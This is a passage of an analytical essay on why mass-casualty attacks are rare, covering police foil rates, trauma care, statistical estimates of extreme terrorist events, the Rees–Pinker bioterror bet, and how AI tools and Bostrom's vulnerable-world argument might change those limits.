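The official foil rate here is 68%. But without the police, only 66 of the plans would have led to attacks. The police prevented 34 of those, or 52%. Far more plans ended because the plotters gave up.

Undercover operations make the middle rows of the table especially hard to fill in. If an officer poses as an accomplice and supplies a fake weapon, nobody can know whether the suspect would have found a real one. Some police forces also have an interest in presenting vague talk as a serious plot.

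Foil rates can also understate how much security institutions contribute. They leave out people who never start a plot because they expect to be caught, and people who drop one after a police visit that leads to no charge. A better measure would record how far each plot had got when the police intervened, and whether the plotters already had a working weapon and a target.

Police also have less time to stop an attack than they used to. The institute reports that in 2005 attackers took an average of 18 months to go from their first contact with extremist material to an attack. By 2016 the average was about 13 months, and now the process can take a few weeks. Police may not be able to foil as large a share of plots that develop this quickly.

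### Surviving an attack

Hospitals also contribute to resilience by saving assault victims who would otherwise have died. *Murder and Medicine* (Harris, Thomas and colleagues, 2002) found that the share of serious assaults in the United States that killed the victim fell by 2.5% to 4.5% a year between 1960 and 1999, although weapons were becoming more dangerous. The paper compared counties with different medical resources and concluded that better trauma care was the main reason.

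According to Eckberg (2014), in *Trends in Conflict*, Harris and colleagues argued that without the improvement the United States could have had up to 70,000 homicides a year in the 1990s, three to four times the actual number. If that is right, anyone who measured violence by homicides would have missed most of its growth.

Eckberg doubts that it is right, because the calculation depends on how many assaults the police recorded, and they began to record far more of them. Emergency call centres, computers and new attitudes to domestic violence led police to record cases they would once have ignored or classed as minor. More minor cases make the average assault look less deadly even if medicine has not changed. In surveys from the 1990s, 71% of victims of aggravated assault had no injury.

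He therefore compared homicides with the serious injuries reported in a national survey of crime victims. On that measure, lethality was the same in 1999 as in 1973. Berg and Rogers (2025), in *Trends in the Lethality of Crime*, used the same survey for a later period but divided homicides by all assaults, including threats, and found a steep rise in lethality.

| Source | Deaths compared with | Period | Deaths per 1,000 cases |
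|---|---|---|---|
| Harris and colleagues' measure, recalculated by Eckberg | Serious assaults recorded by police | 1960 to 1999 | 55.7 to 16.7 |
| Eckberg | Serious injuries reported in a survey | 1973 to 1999 | 59 to 59 |
| Berg and Rogers | All assaults and threats reported in a survey | 1994 to 2020 | 2.0 to 7.2 |

Each measure has problems. The survey misses homeless people and many of the young men most at risk of being shot. Berg and Rogers attribute the recent rise in lethality mainly to more guns and more powerful ones, but the lethality of assaults without guns also rose 2.7-fold. Lethality may have risen because minor assaults declined faster than serious ones.

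Direct studies of hospitals point to a smaller benefit than Harris and colleagues suggest. Eckberg reports that major trauma centres typically reduce deaths among injured patients by 15% to 20%. In San Diego, a new trauma system eliminated about 92% of preventable deaths, but doctors had judged only 11% of deaths preventable, so total deaths fell by about a tenth. More than half of the Americans shot dead between 1992 and 1995 died before receiving any care. Medical care could still have improved despite the flat trend in Eckberg's data, if deadlier guns offset the gains.

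A mass attack would also strain hospitals in a way that ordinary assaults do not. In a 1998–1999 survey, 91% of American emergency departments already reported overcrowding.

Public health matters most for weapons that spread. After the anthrax letters, American officials gave preventive antibiotics to thousands of people who might have been exposed, but researchers can only model how many illnesses this prevented. Lum and colleagues set aside medical studies, one of which simulated a smallpox attack on a population without immunity. In the simulation, vaccinating everyone before or immediately after the attack controlled the epidemic better than vaccinating only selected people, but selective vaccination prevented more cases per dose.

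Covid-19 has since tested public health defences more severely. Governments had plans, laboratories and, within a year, vaccines, but the disease still killed at least seven million people by official counts. Strong public health defences are therefore unlikely to explain why nobody has caused a deadly epidemic.

### Do enough people want to kill?

The main rival explanation is that very few people want to commit mass murder. In *The Missing Martyrs* (2011), the sociologist Charles Kurzman asks why there are so few Islamist terrorists when anyone with a car could carry out an attack. He estimates that militants had recruited fewer than one in 100,000 of the world's Muslims since 2001. Police can't guard every pavement, so car attacks would be common if many drivers wanted to kill.

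A rough calculation for the West gives a similar impression. The 2026 Index records 53 terrorist attacks there in 2025. If the police stopped about two thirds of all plots, there were fewer than 200 plots among some 700 million adults, or about one for every four million. Had the police stopped none of them, there would have been three times as many attacks, which is still tiny for a population of that size. This leaves out deterrence, though, and some other adults might also plan attacks if nobody enforced the law.

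Many attackers have aims other than killing a lot of people. Most hijackers around 1970 wanted transport or money, and in 1980 three men seized an Air France plane over Beirut to draw attention to the disappearance of a religious leader. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism researcher at the RAND Corporation, wrote in the 1970s that terrorists wanted a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead. He later revised this view because some attackers had begun to want both.

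Differences between ideologies show how much an attacker's aim matters. Religiously motivated attackers carried out just over 10% of the terrorist attacks in the West since 2007 but caused 53% of the deaths, so their attacks killed about ten times as many people on average as other attacks. Almost all of the deadly religious attacks were jihadist. Attackers of all ideologies lived under roughly the same laws and could buy much the same weapons. Intent probably explains a large part of the difference, but not all of it, because some jihadists also had training or help from abroad.

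Relying on intent is uncomfortable because it can change quickly. The institute describes online communities that keep scoreboards of how many people each attacker has killed. For someone who wants to rise on such a list, seeking attention means trying to kill more people.

### Telling scarce intent from good security

Airline pilots come close to a natural experiment, because security can do little to stop them once they are at the controls. If the world has had an average of 200,000 airline pilots over the past 30 years, and five of them have deliberately crashed a passenger plane, the rate is roughly one in a million pilots a year. This suggests that intent is very rare even among people who have the means, although the rate might be higher among people in general because airlines select and monitor their pilots.

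In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got banned items through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. If many people had been trying to bring down airliners, checkpoints that weak should have let some of them succeed. Either few were trying, or the checkpoints deterred people who did not know how often screening failed.

Governments could test whether attacks are rare because security deters them or because few people intend to carry them out. They could introduce a measure at randomly chosen sites, or at different times in different places, and count attempts as well as successes. If attempts fell only where the measure applied, and did not rise nearby, deterrence would explain the fall. If attempts were just as rare at unprotected sites, scarce intent would be the better explanation. But the American government applied its measures everywhere at once in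 1973, and most governments have done the same since.

On present evidence, how much security institutions contributed depends on the kind of harm. Security probably explains most of the fall in American hijacking attempts, which were numerous before they dropped by about four fifths. For ordinary terrorism in the West, police may prevent half to two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise happen. That saves many lives, but a reduction of that size cannot explain why almost nobody attempts to kill thousands. Scarce intent and lack of skill are much more plausible explanations.

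The two explanations also depend on each other. Investigators can follow serious suspects closely because there are only a few hundred of them. In Britain, the Prevent programme, which tries to steer people away from terrorism, received 8,778 referrals in the year to March 2025, 27% more than the year before. Officials had to pick out the few dangerous people among them. If ten times as many people wanted to attack, or could, the police would have far less time for each one, and the share of plots they foiled would probably fall as the number of plots rose.

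## Can a record without catastrophe rule one out?

Twenty-five years have passed without another attack like the one on 11 September 2001. How reassuring that is depends on how often such attacks would happen if the danger had stayed the same. There have been too few to measure that rate directly, so statisticians have estimated it from the thousands of smaller attacks.

### Heavy tails

Adult height follows a bell curve. Most people are close to the average, and nobody has ever been twice as tall as that. Town sizes have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most towns are small but a few cities have thousands of times as many people. Death tolls from terrorist attacks are distributed more like town sizes. Over nine in ten deadly attacks kill fewer than ten people, while a few kill hundreds.

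The simplest heavy-tailed pattern is a power law, in which attacks that are ten times deadlier are always rarer by the same factor, whether the death toll rises from 10 to 100 or from 100 to 1,000. Under a bell curve, that factor grows so quickly that extreme events become practically impossible. If attacks follow a power law, the deadliest one so far is a poor guide to how deadly a future one could be.

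### Was 11 September a freak event?

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked whether the September 11 attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people, was too large to have been anticipated from the record of other attacks. They first removed it from a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007, so that it could not influence their estimate of how likely such an attack was. The largest remaining attack, a 2007 truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500 people.

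They then set aside the small attacks, because a curve that fits attacks with one or two deaths may fit the large ones badly. That left 994 attacks with ten or more deaths, which they call the tail. A power law with an exponent of about 2.4 fitted the tail well, meaning that the frequency of attacks with exactly x deaths falls in proportion to x^−2.4. Adding up all the attacks with x deaths or more gives a simpler formula:

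*share of tail attacks that kill at least x people = (x/10)^−1.4*

About one in 25 attacks in the tail (10^−1.4) kills at least 100 people. About one in 25 of those kills at least 1,000, which is about one in 630 of all attacks in the tail. For 2,749 deaths, the share is about one in 2,600. With 994 attacks in the tail, the expected number at least as deadly as 11 September is 994 divided by 2,600, or about 0.38. If attacks are independent, there is a 68% chance of no such attack and a 32% chance of at least one.

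The exponent is an estimate, and a few different attacks would have changed it. To allow for this, Clauset and Woodard drew 13,274 attacks at random from their list, with repeats allowed, fitted the curve again and recalculated the chance, repeating the process 10,000 times. The average was 30%, and 90% of the results lay between 20% and 41%. When they also let the start of the tail vary between draws, the average rose to 35% and the range widened to between 18% and 67%.

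They also tried two curves that fall faster than a power law at the far end. One gave a chance of 19% and the other 11%, and standard tests did not show which of the three curves fitted best. They therefore put the chance at 11% to 35% over the 40 years. They would have called the attack a statistical outlier only if the chance had been below about 1%.

Applying the same method only to attacks from before 1998, most of them international, Clauset and Woodard estimate a 48% chance of an attack the size of September 11 over the whole period. An analyst before 2001 could have concluded that such an attack was quite likely, even though none had happened in three decades.

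The database contains only attacks that took place, so, as Clauset and Woodard note, the figures already reflect past prevention. The estimate therefore does not measure what attackers could do if nobody stopped them. Organised groups carried out most of the largest attacks, so the curve describes terrorism as a whole rather than lone actors. The curve is least reliable for biological attacks, because there are so few cases from which to fit its tail. Clauset and Woodard put the chance that a chemical or biological attack would have killed as many people as the 11 September attacks at about 2%, because chemical and biological attacks were rare at every size.

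### The forecast for 2012 to 2021

Clauset and Woodard used the same method to forecast the chance that at least one attack as deadly as 11 September would occur between 2012 and 2021. That chance depends mainly on how many deadly attacks of any size occur, so they considered three scenarios.

| Deadly attacks per year | Log-normal curve | Stretched exponential curve | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
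| 400 ("optimistic") | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| 2,000 ("status quo") | 19% | 31% | 46% |
| 10,000 ("pessimistic") | 64% | 82% | 94% |

In *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, Mohler (2013) modelled the number of attacks separately and considered the middle scenario the most likely. Worldwide deaths from terrorism peaked during the decade, in 2014 or 2015 depending on the database.

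No single attack in those ten years is generally thought to have killed as many as 2,749 people. The closest case is Islamic State's assault on the Yazidis around Sinjar in August 2014. A later survey estimated that about 3,100 people died within days, roughly half of them by execution. Most people would call it genocide or a military campaign rather than a terrorist attack. The Hamas assault of October 2023 came after the forecast period and killed fewer than half as many people as the attack on New York. In the middle scenario, the power law predicts about two attacks per decade at least as deadly as the Hamas assault.

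If the Sinjar killings do not count, the decade passed without an attack of the kind forecast, but that hardly tests the forecast. In the middle scenario, the chance of no such attack was between 54% and 81%, depending on the curve. Because this outcome was more likely than not under all three curves, it can't show which curve is right.

### Can one unchanging process be assumed?

The journal published five replies besides Mohler's, and several object that the method treats every attack since 1968 as a draw from one fixed distribution. The political scientist Jeff Gill (2013) writes that this is "clearly not the case empirically". Home-grown terrorism in Western Europe fell dramatically after groups such as the Provisional IRA disappeared, while in Eastern Europe it was almost unknown before the Soviet collapse and common afterwards. Schoenberg (2013) points out that one of Clauset and Woodard's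 own graphs shows the number of attacks changing over time.

White (2013) uses assassinations of American presidents to illustrate the problem. In 1864 no president had been assassinated, so a forecaster relying on the record would have expected no assassinations in the next 40 years. Assassins then killed three of the ten presidents who served between 1865 and 1901. A forecaster in 1902 who relied on the previous 40 years would have expected five more assassinations during the century, but there was one.

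Clauset and Woodard had already conceded part of this. They write that it would be foolish to believe in a fixed process over very long periods, and they list technology among the things likely to change the process. But they have a reasonable defence for assuming one in the period they studied. Deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, while the share that killed at least ten people stayed at about 8%.

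A forecaster can allow for a changing number of attacks by using scenarios, as Clauset and Woodard did. A change in the mix of attack sizes, which a new weapon might cause, would be harder to handle. In *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013), they reply that their framework does not require attacks to be identical and independent, and that a better understanding of how attacks are related could be added to it. That is true, but their published numbers still depend on the assumption.

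The other main dispute is about the far end of the tail. Reich and Porter (2013) counted 102 attacks with more than 50 deaths and 33 with more than 100, leaving out 11 September. The table adds 11 September back and compares the record with the simple power law.

| Deaths in the attack | Attacks expected from the power law | Attacks recorded |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | 105 | 103 |
| More than 100 | 40 | 34 |
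| 500 or more | 4 | 1 or 2 |
| 2,749 or more | 0.4 | 1 |

The fit is excellent at 50 deaths and a little worse at 100. Above that, there are too few attacks to judge. Reich and Porter fitted a more flexible curve and found that the estimated chance of an attack as deadly as 11 September depends on where the tail begins. The chance is about 9% if the tail begins at 10 deaths, 1% if it begins at 50, and close to zero if it begins at 100. They compare small attacks to thunderstorms and the largest ones to tropical storms, which have different causes, so data on small attacks may be of little use for estimating the risk of the largest.

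Mohler found something similar for explosives. Clauset and Woodard had put the chance of a bombing as deadly as 11 September at 37%, but Mohler fitted a separate curve to the 43 deadliest bombings and got about 4%. He also notes that a power law has no upper limit. Taken literally, it implies a 5% chance that the deadliest attack of the period would have killed more than about 12,000 people, and he asks whether knives or guns could ever kill that many. Kelly would say they could not, and the record supports him for attacks by one person.

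In their rejoinder, Clauset and Woodard argue that fitting a flexible curve to a few dozen attacks can easily produce a pattern that is only due to chance. They prefer the power law because it is simple and because researchers have proposed mechanisms that would produce it. Thirty-three attacks are too few to settle the disagreement. The published ranges may also understate the uncertainty. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the resampling method on simulated data with a known answer. In two of their six tests, ranges that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so only 64% and 71% of the time.

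Estimates of the chance that terrorists would kill this many people in one attack between 1968 and 2007 therefore run from almost nothing to about a third, although such an attack did happen. In a passage of *Enlightenment Now* reprinted in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, the psychologist Steven Pinker accepts that attacks and wars have heavy tails, but thinks the data at the far end are too scattered to show how likely the worst cases are. The discussants' results support him, but they also mean that the same data cannot show that the worst cases are negligible.

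### What zero events can show

For a nuclear explosion set off by terrorists, there is no tail to fit because there are no cases at all. The absence still contains some information. If the chance of an event is p each year, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest annual risk that n quiet years have not made implausible:

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p is about 3/n*

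If an event has not happened in n years, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its annual probability at about 3/n. No individual or small group has set off a nuclear bomb in the 81 years since 1945, so the upper bound is 3/81, or 3.7% a year. A risk that high would mean about a 31% chance in the next ten years. The true risk may be far lower, but the record alone cannot show that it is.

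Ruling out even a low annual risk takes a very long record. Righetti estimated the chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic at about 0.15% a year. Ruling out a higher risk would take 2,000 years without such an epidemic. Genetic engineering has existed for about 50 years, so the record only rules out a risk above 6% a year. A belief that the risk is well below 6% must therefore rest on something else, such as evidence about attackers' skill and motives or society's defences.

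The rule also depends on the risk having stayed the same. The thousands of years without a nuclear explosion before 1945 are not evidence about the risk of one now, because nobody could have caused one then. If a new tool changed the risk two years ago, only those two years count, and they are compatible with any annual risk up to 78%. A long record without catastrophe is therefore least useful just after a change in technology, when people most want to know whether the change was dangerous.

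The philosopher Toby Ord applies the same kind of reasoning to natural disasters. According to *Exaggerating the risks*, a series critical of his work, he argues from the fossil record that the natural risk of human extinction can't be much above 0.1% per century. The rule of three gives the same figure, since *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 3,000 centuries. But Ord accepts that the record is a weaker guide to pandemics today, because populations are larger, denser and better connected.

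*A Detailed Critique* adds that survivors will always find a record without human extinction, however high the risk was, because extinction would leave nobody to record it. This is a good reason to distrust the record as evidence about extinction risk. The problem hardly affects the record of attacks that kill a million people, because billions would survive to record them.

### The bet on a million casualties

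The rule of three also requires agreement that nothing has happened. A bet between Pinker and the astronomer Martin Rees shows how hard such agreement can be to reach. Rees predicted that a single case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period beginning before 2021. Pinker took the bet in 2017 for $400, with the winnings going to charity. The terms exclude natural pandemics but include accidents, and they count people who need hospital treatment as casualties.

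The two men explain their reasons in a joint article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021). Rees, who says he hoped to lose the bet, thinks that rare, extreme events account for most of the risk in biology, just as one crash can wipe out years of gains in a financial market. Making a nuclear weapon takes large, conspicuous equipment, whereas biotechnology equipment is small-scale and has many legitimate uses, and no government can enforce rules about it everywhere. His worst fear is a loner with expertise who thinks there are too many people and does not care who dies.

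Pinker argues that something so extreme and specific is unlikely to happen if it never has before. Few people want senseless destruction, and only a small fraction of them have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a dangerous virus. Complex plots also tend to fail through accidents, incompetence, defection or surveillance. He adds that forecasters have an incentive to be gloomy, because people regard pessimists as responsible and optimists as naive.

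Pinker could be right to take the bet even if Rees is right to worry about the next fifty years. The bet ran for under four years at even odds, so Rees needed an annual risk of about 16% for an even chance of winning. At Righetti's figure of 0.15% a year, the chance of a lone-attacker epidemic in four years is 0.6%, and even at 1% a year it is about 4%.

COVID-19 then far exceeded the threshold. Pinker would win if the virus had passed naturally from animals to people, and Rees would win if it had escaped from a laboratory. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, but both men thought a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology was possible and agreed to wait. By June they were writing that they might never settle the bet.

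The origin of SARS-CoV-2 was still an open scientific question in 2025. That June, an expert group advising the World Health Organization reported that it had not received much of the information it needed, and the WHO (2025) kept every hypothesis open. CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* reports that China had not handed over hundreds of early viral sequences or details of work at the Wuhan laboratories. According to Global News, the group thought the available evidence supported an animal origin. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025), by contrast, presents a laboratory origin as settled.

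The argument intensified again in 2026, which *Animal spillover?* (Carlson, 2026) attributes to the release of the pandemic diaries of Anthony Fauci, the former head of infectious disease research in the US government. According to *This is Going to Surprise Some People* (Turley, 2026), Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to the pandemic, told CNN that a leak was the most likely explanation. In October, *Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses* (Weissman, 2026) calculated odds that strongly favour a research-related origin, but experts disagree about the judgements behind the result, which concern how likely each piece of evidence would be under each hypothesis. American intelligence agencies still hold unpublished records, which a retired CIA officer says they could release (Kamb, 2026, *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*).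 The bet appears to remain unsettled.

If the virus did come from a laboratory, the past 50 years contain one biological catastrophe of human origin instead of none. The simplest estimate of the risk would then be 2% a year, and the upper bound would rise from 6% to about 9%. These figures would measure the risk of accidents. Such an accident would show that the work of a few scientists can kill millions, which Kelly's limit on lone killers does not allow for, but it would not be evidence of how many people want to kill millions on purpose.

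### How many people have had the choice?

Counting years can also make the record look more informative than it is. A year without catastrophe is evidence of restraint only if someone had the means to cause one and chose not to. Pinker's point that few people want senseless destruction comes from observing people who mostly lacked the means.

Gwern pointed out in his reply to Tabarrok that perhaps fewer than ten governments have ever been able to consider building a bomb that could devastate a continent. Even if a quarter of such governments were willing to build one, there would still be about a 6% chance that none out of ten did. Gwern also finds it discouraging that several of them went some way towards other unusual designs, such as the neutron bomb.

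The ten are a small sample and also an unrepresentative one, because governments have populations to protect and many officials who can object. Rees and Pinker agree that states, and even terrorist groups with definite aims, have reason to avoid weapons that spread unpredictably. The loner Rees fears has no such reason, so we can infer little about what he would do from the restraint of governments.

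Airline pilots are a much better sample. The rough estimate that one pilot in a million deliberately crashes a passenger plane each year came from about six million pilot-years. By the rule of three, showing that the holders of some weapon are equally safe would require about three million holder-years without a use. The nuclear states have accumulated a little over 500 holder-years in total.

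## Which features of AI could break the pattern?

Nine governments have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since 1945. If nine million people had weapons that powerful, nearly all of them would have to show the same restraint. AI could increase the number of people able to do great harm and weaken several other limits that have kept harm low. The table pairs each of these limits with the feature of AI most likely to weaken it.

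| What has limited harm | What AI could change | When that would matter | Main reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large plots need helpers, who refuse, quarrel or talk | Software does the helpers' work | The work is mostly planning, writing or programming | Physical work remains, and AI companies can see misuse |
| Few people have the practical skill, and most of them have a lot to lose | Novices get expert advice | The advice covers what people normally learn by doing | Very few people want to kill on this scale |
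| Experts take years to train | Anyone can copy a trained model | The copy runs outside its developer's control | Companies can change or withdraw the models they host |
| Institutions have time to respond | Attackers plan and adapt faster | AI speeds up the slowest step of the attack | Defenders have AI too |
| Each extra victim costs the attacker effort | More people can reach means that spread by themselves | The harm spreads faster than people contain it | Slowing the spread prevents most of the damage |

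### Helpers and experts

Kelly's argument against the lone villain is that the villain needs helpers, who can refuse. In his revised essay on The Technium, he considers whether AI could replace them by solving the villain's technical problems and perhaps even earning the money needed.

A plot with fewer helpers would also be less likely to leak. If each person again has a 2% chance per year of giving the plot away, replacing eleven of twelve plotters with software would triple the chance of keeping the secret for five years, assuming the software could do their work. But Aum also needed people to drive trucks and staff its weapons facilities. AI can replace planners much better than drivers, so it helps most with harm that people do entirely through computers and least with harm that requires someone to handle materials.

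A plotter also takes a risk by using a hosted model, which runs on a company's own computers. The company can record every request, compare it with requests from other accounts and call the police. The plotter leaves a much fuller written trail than Zawahiri did when he queried a telephone bill. But the company still has to recognise the plot, which is hard if each request looks innocent.

Expert advice from AI may matter more than the extra labour it provides, because lack of skill was the main obstacle for both Aum's and al-Qaeda's biologists. Amodei thinks the few people able to release a plague usually have too much to lose to want to do it. AI's advice could give the same ability to people with much less to lose. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he describes most individual attackers as disturbed and unpredictable, and suggests that "the unskilled ones" might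 have gained the most from AI.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. If 100,000 experts can do something terrible and one in ten million of them tries each year, they make one attempt a century on average. If AI gives the same ability to ten million other people, who are ten times as likely to try, those people make ten attempts a year. The rate rises a hundredfold because the new group is larger, and another tenfold because its members have weaker reasons to hold back. A tenfold difference is not extreme, since Righetti's estimates of the share who would try vary about thirtyfold with training.

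For this to happen, AI would have to teach tacit knowledge as well as facts. Researchers can test whether it does in trials with novices. AI might also have given Asahara the outside expert advice he lacked. But a leader who surrounds himself with flatterers may also reject bad news from an AI, and a novice can't easily tell good advice from a mistake stated confidently.

Intent to cause mass harm would still be rare. The disturbed attackers Amodei describes may also lack the patience for months of failed laboratory work, even with good instruction. But if ten million people have the ability instead of 100,000, the share who intend harm must be 100 times smaller to keep the number of potential attackers the same.

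### Copies and speed

Islamic State's vehicle bombs declined in quality when its engineers died. A trained AI model can still be used after its makers die, and copying it costs almost nothing. A new model also reaches all its users at once, while universities train experts gradually. If users can learn a dangerous skill from it, the number of people with that skill could jump within weeks.

Copying is most worrying for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. A company that discovers misuse of a hosted model can close accounts or change the model for everyone, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that is already on thousands of computers. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, but retraining weakens that protection. The largest models also need expensive hardware, but this limits fewer people as computers get cheaper.

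The effect of speed is less obvious. If attackers and defenders both get faster by the same factor, neither side should gain. But a commenter on Tabarrok's essay points out that some steps in a defence may take a fixed time because people have to be involved, so attackers could gain. The commenter isn't sure that this matters in practice.

For example, suppose attackers need 100 days to exploit a newly discovered software flaw. The software's maker needs 50 days to write a fix, and managers and customers need another 10 to approve and install it, so the fix is in place 40 days before the attackers are ready. If AI makes the technical work on both sides twenty times faster, the attackers need 5 days and the maker needs 2.5, but approval and installation still take 10. The fix is then in place 7.5 days after the attackers are ready, even though AI sped up both sides' technical work equally.

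Governments often take longer than ten days to respond. Hijackings from American airports surged in the late 1960s, but the airports did not introduce metal detectors until 1973. Attackers also face delays, because deliveries, construction and laboratory work take about as long as before, however quickly someone writes the plan. Speed should therefore help attackers most in computer security and much less in physical attacks.

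### When damage no longer depends on effort

Kelly's limit of a few hundred deaths comes from weapons such as guns and fire. A gunman has to keep firing to kill more people, and an arsonist can kill only the people within reach of the fire. A biological or digital virus, however, keeps spreading without any more work from the person who released it.

How far a disease spreads depends on its reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. If that number is 2 and nothing slows the spread, one case leads to about a million new cases in the twentieth round of infection. If it is 0.9, one case leads to about ten cases, including the first, and the outbreak dies out. An attacker who starts the outbreak deliberately puts in the same effort either way. AI would matter by letting more people start such an outbreak, but the damage would depend mostly on how well society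 contained it.

This makes resilience more valuable, because a defence that pushes the number below one prevents nearly all the harm without stopping the attack. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) makes a related point about "recipes for ruin", simple and immensely destructive procedures that are almost impossible to control. Its author, the physicist Michael Nielsen, once thought that the laws of physics and the level of technology alone determined whether such recipes exist. He now thinks their existence also depends on facts such as which antibodies people's immune systems can make.

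Chris Said, replying to Tabarrok, doubts that vaccines alone could keep up if new viruses became easy to make. People might need hundreds of vaccines, because any one vaccine can protect against only a limited range of viruses. Society would then have to rely on isolation or on sterilising technology such as ultraviolet light, which he expects to have drawbacks. But these measures work against many viruses at once, including new ones.

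### Kelly's reply

Kelly argues on The Technium that as AI becomes able to replace a villain's helpers, society can use the same AI to identify, block and prevent its abuse. This is plausible because defenders have far more money, staff and computers than any lone attacker, and AI companies can give them new models first.

But with this reply, Kelly has in effect moved from the no-growth claim to the defence claim. If AI removes the need for cooperation, much of the limit on what one person can do lasts only as long as defenders keep up, so his theory now requires evidence that defenders will use AI widely enough and soon enough.

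In the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom, one commenter notes that inventing a protective technology does not put it in place. A dangerous technology might need to work only once, while the protection might have to work everywhere, all the time. The same commenter adds that far more people want to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one. The essay's author replies that the outcome depends on relative cost, so a protective technology works only if it is cheap enough to counter the dangerous one.

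### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers what would happen if protection came too late or not at all. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, and Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than careful policy.

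Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which glass, metal and a battery would have been enough.

In that world Szilard could not have kept the secret for long. He would have had to tell other physicists why to persuade them to stop publishing, and someone else would eventually have had the same idea. A ban on nuclear physics would have made every dismissed student wonder what the government was hiding, and no government could have confiscated all the glass and metal. Bostrom's optimistic version ends with ruined cities, informers and police raids on private homes, and his pessimistic version ends with civil wars fought with nuclear weapons.

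Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless society changes in certain ways. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. At present, police cannot reliably stop every small group, no world authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have very diverse motives. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

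Even if AI is not a black ball itself, it could turn another technology into one by making it easier to use. Bostrom judges a technology by both its ease of use and its destructiveness. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, he thinks most cities might survive. If the same effort could release a disease that kills billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years. AI that let one person do the work of five, or finish it in a month, could therefore turn a grey ball into a black one even if nobody invented a new weapon.

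### Why ordinary policing might not be enough

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people today. Police in the West may, at best, stop about two thirds of ordinary terrorist plots. If each of these 8,000 people could destroy a city and police stopped the same share of them, about 2,700 would remain, more than the number of cities with a million inhabitants.

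The usual alternatives also have gaps. The threat of punishment does not deter people who accept their own death. Controls on materials fail if the materials are in every home, and secrecy only delays rediscovery.

Even halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would reduce the risk only slightly. Nobody knows how many attackers a new technology would require, and Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. Halving prevents a catastrophe only if the number required lies between the new total and the old one. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the possibilities cover three to six orders of magnitude, halving removes between 5% and 10% of the risk, which matches Bostrom's estimate.

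He concludes that general protection would require police who can intercept almost anyone preparing mass destruction. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI software analyses the recordings as they arrive, and officers review whatever it flags. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. For today's population that is about $1.1 trillion a year, roughly what the United States allocated to fighting terrorism in the whole decade after 2001. So AI might make such surveillance affordable while also strengthening the case for it.

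### The objections

The economist Robin Hanson questions the premise that small groups are becoming more destructive in a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He says he has seen no data series showing such a trend with guns, germs or computers. He quotes Anders Sandberg, then Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, who found that the theoretical lethality of weapons rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. But per dollar, nuclear weapons were about as lethal as a Kalashnikov rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors.

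This agrees with the record of fires, bombs and shootings, but it is less reassuring about AI. A per-dollar comparison includes the cost of developing and building the weapon. Someone who downloads a model pays almost none of its development cost, and the model might replace part of the support team.

Nielsen thinks the lack of past disasters leaves the question open. He describes an imaginary planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium grains. Its inhabitants would hardly know what fire was, and would find it implausible until they understood enough chemistry to start one that burned the whole surface. As an alternative to Bostrom's view, Nielsen proposes the "Friendly World Hypothesis" that even with today's limited policing, dangers that would make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to arise. He sees a range of positions between the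 two. Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that his own hypothesis is false.

Hanson also cites the lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law". Some extreme scenarios favour stronger government and others favour weaker government, and he thinks it may be very hard to weigh them against each other. In his paper, Bostrom barely discusses scenarios that favour weaker government because he considers the dangers well known.

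Those dangers are a large part of the harm that the $140 leaves out. If the software wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each year, it would report about eight million innocent people, or a thousand for each real plotter if there were 8,000 plotters. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people per plotter. It is hard to imagine anyone accepting that before the first attack, when the system would do the most good. He also acknowledges that a despot could use the system against opponents, and that people with unpopular beliefs could no longer protect themselves by staying anonymous.

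Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, object to the political thinking behind such proposals. They argue that measures taken in the name of humanity could serve a global security elite and extend existing international hierarchies. Their argument is a good reason to ask who would control the cameras, though it does not show that the technological danger is unreal.

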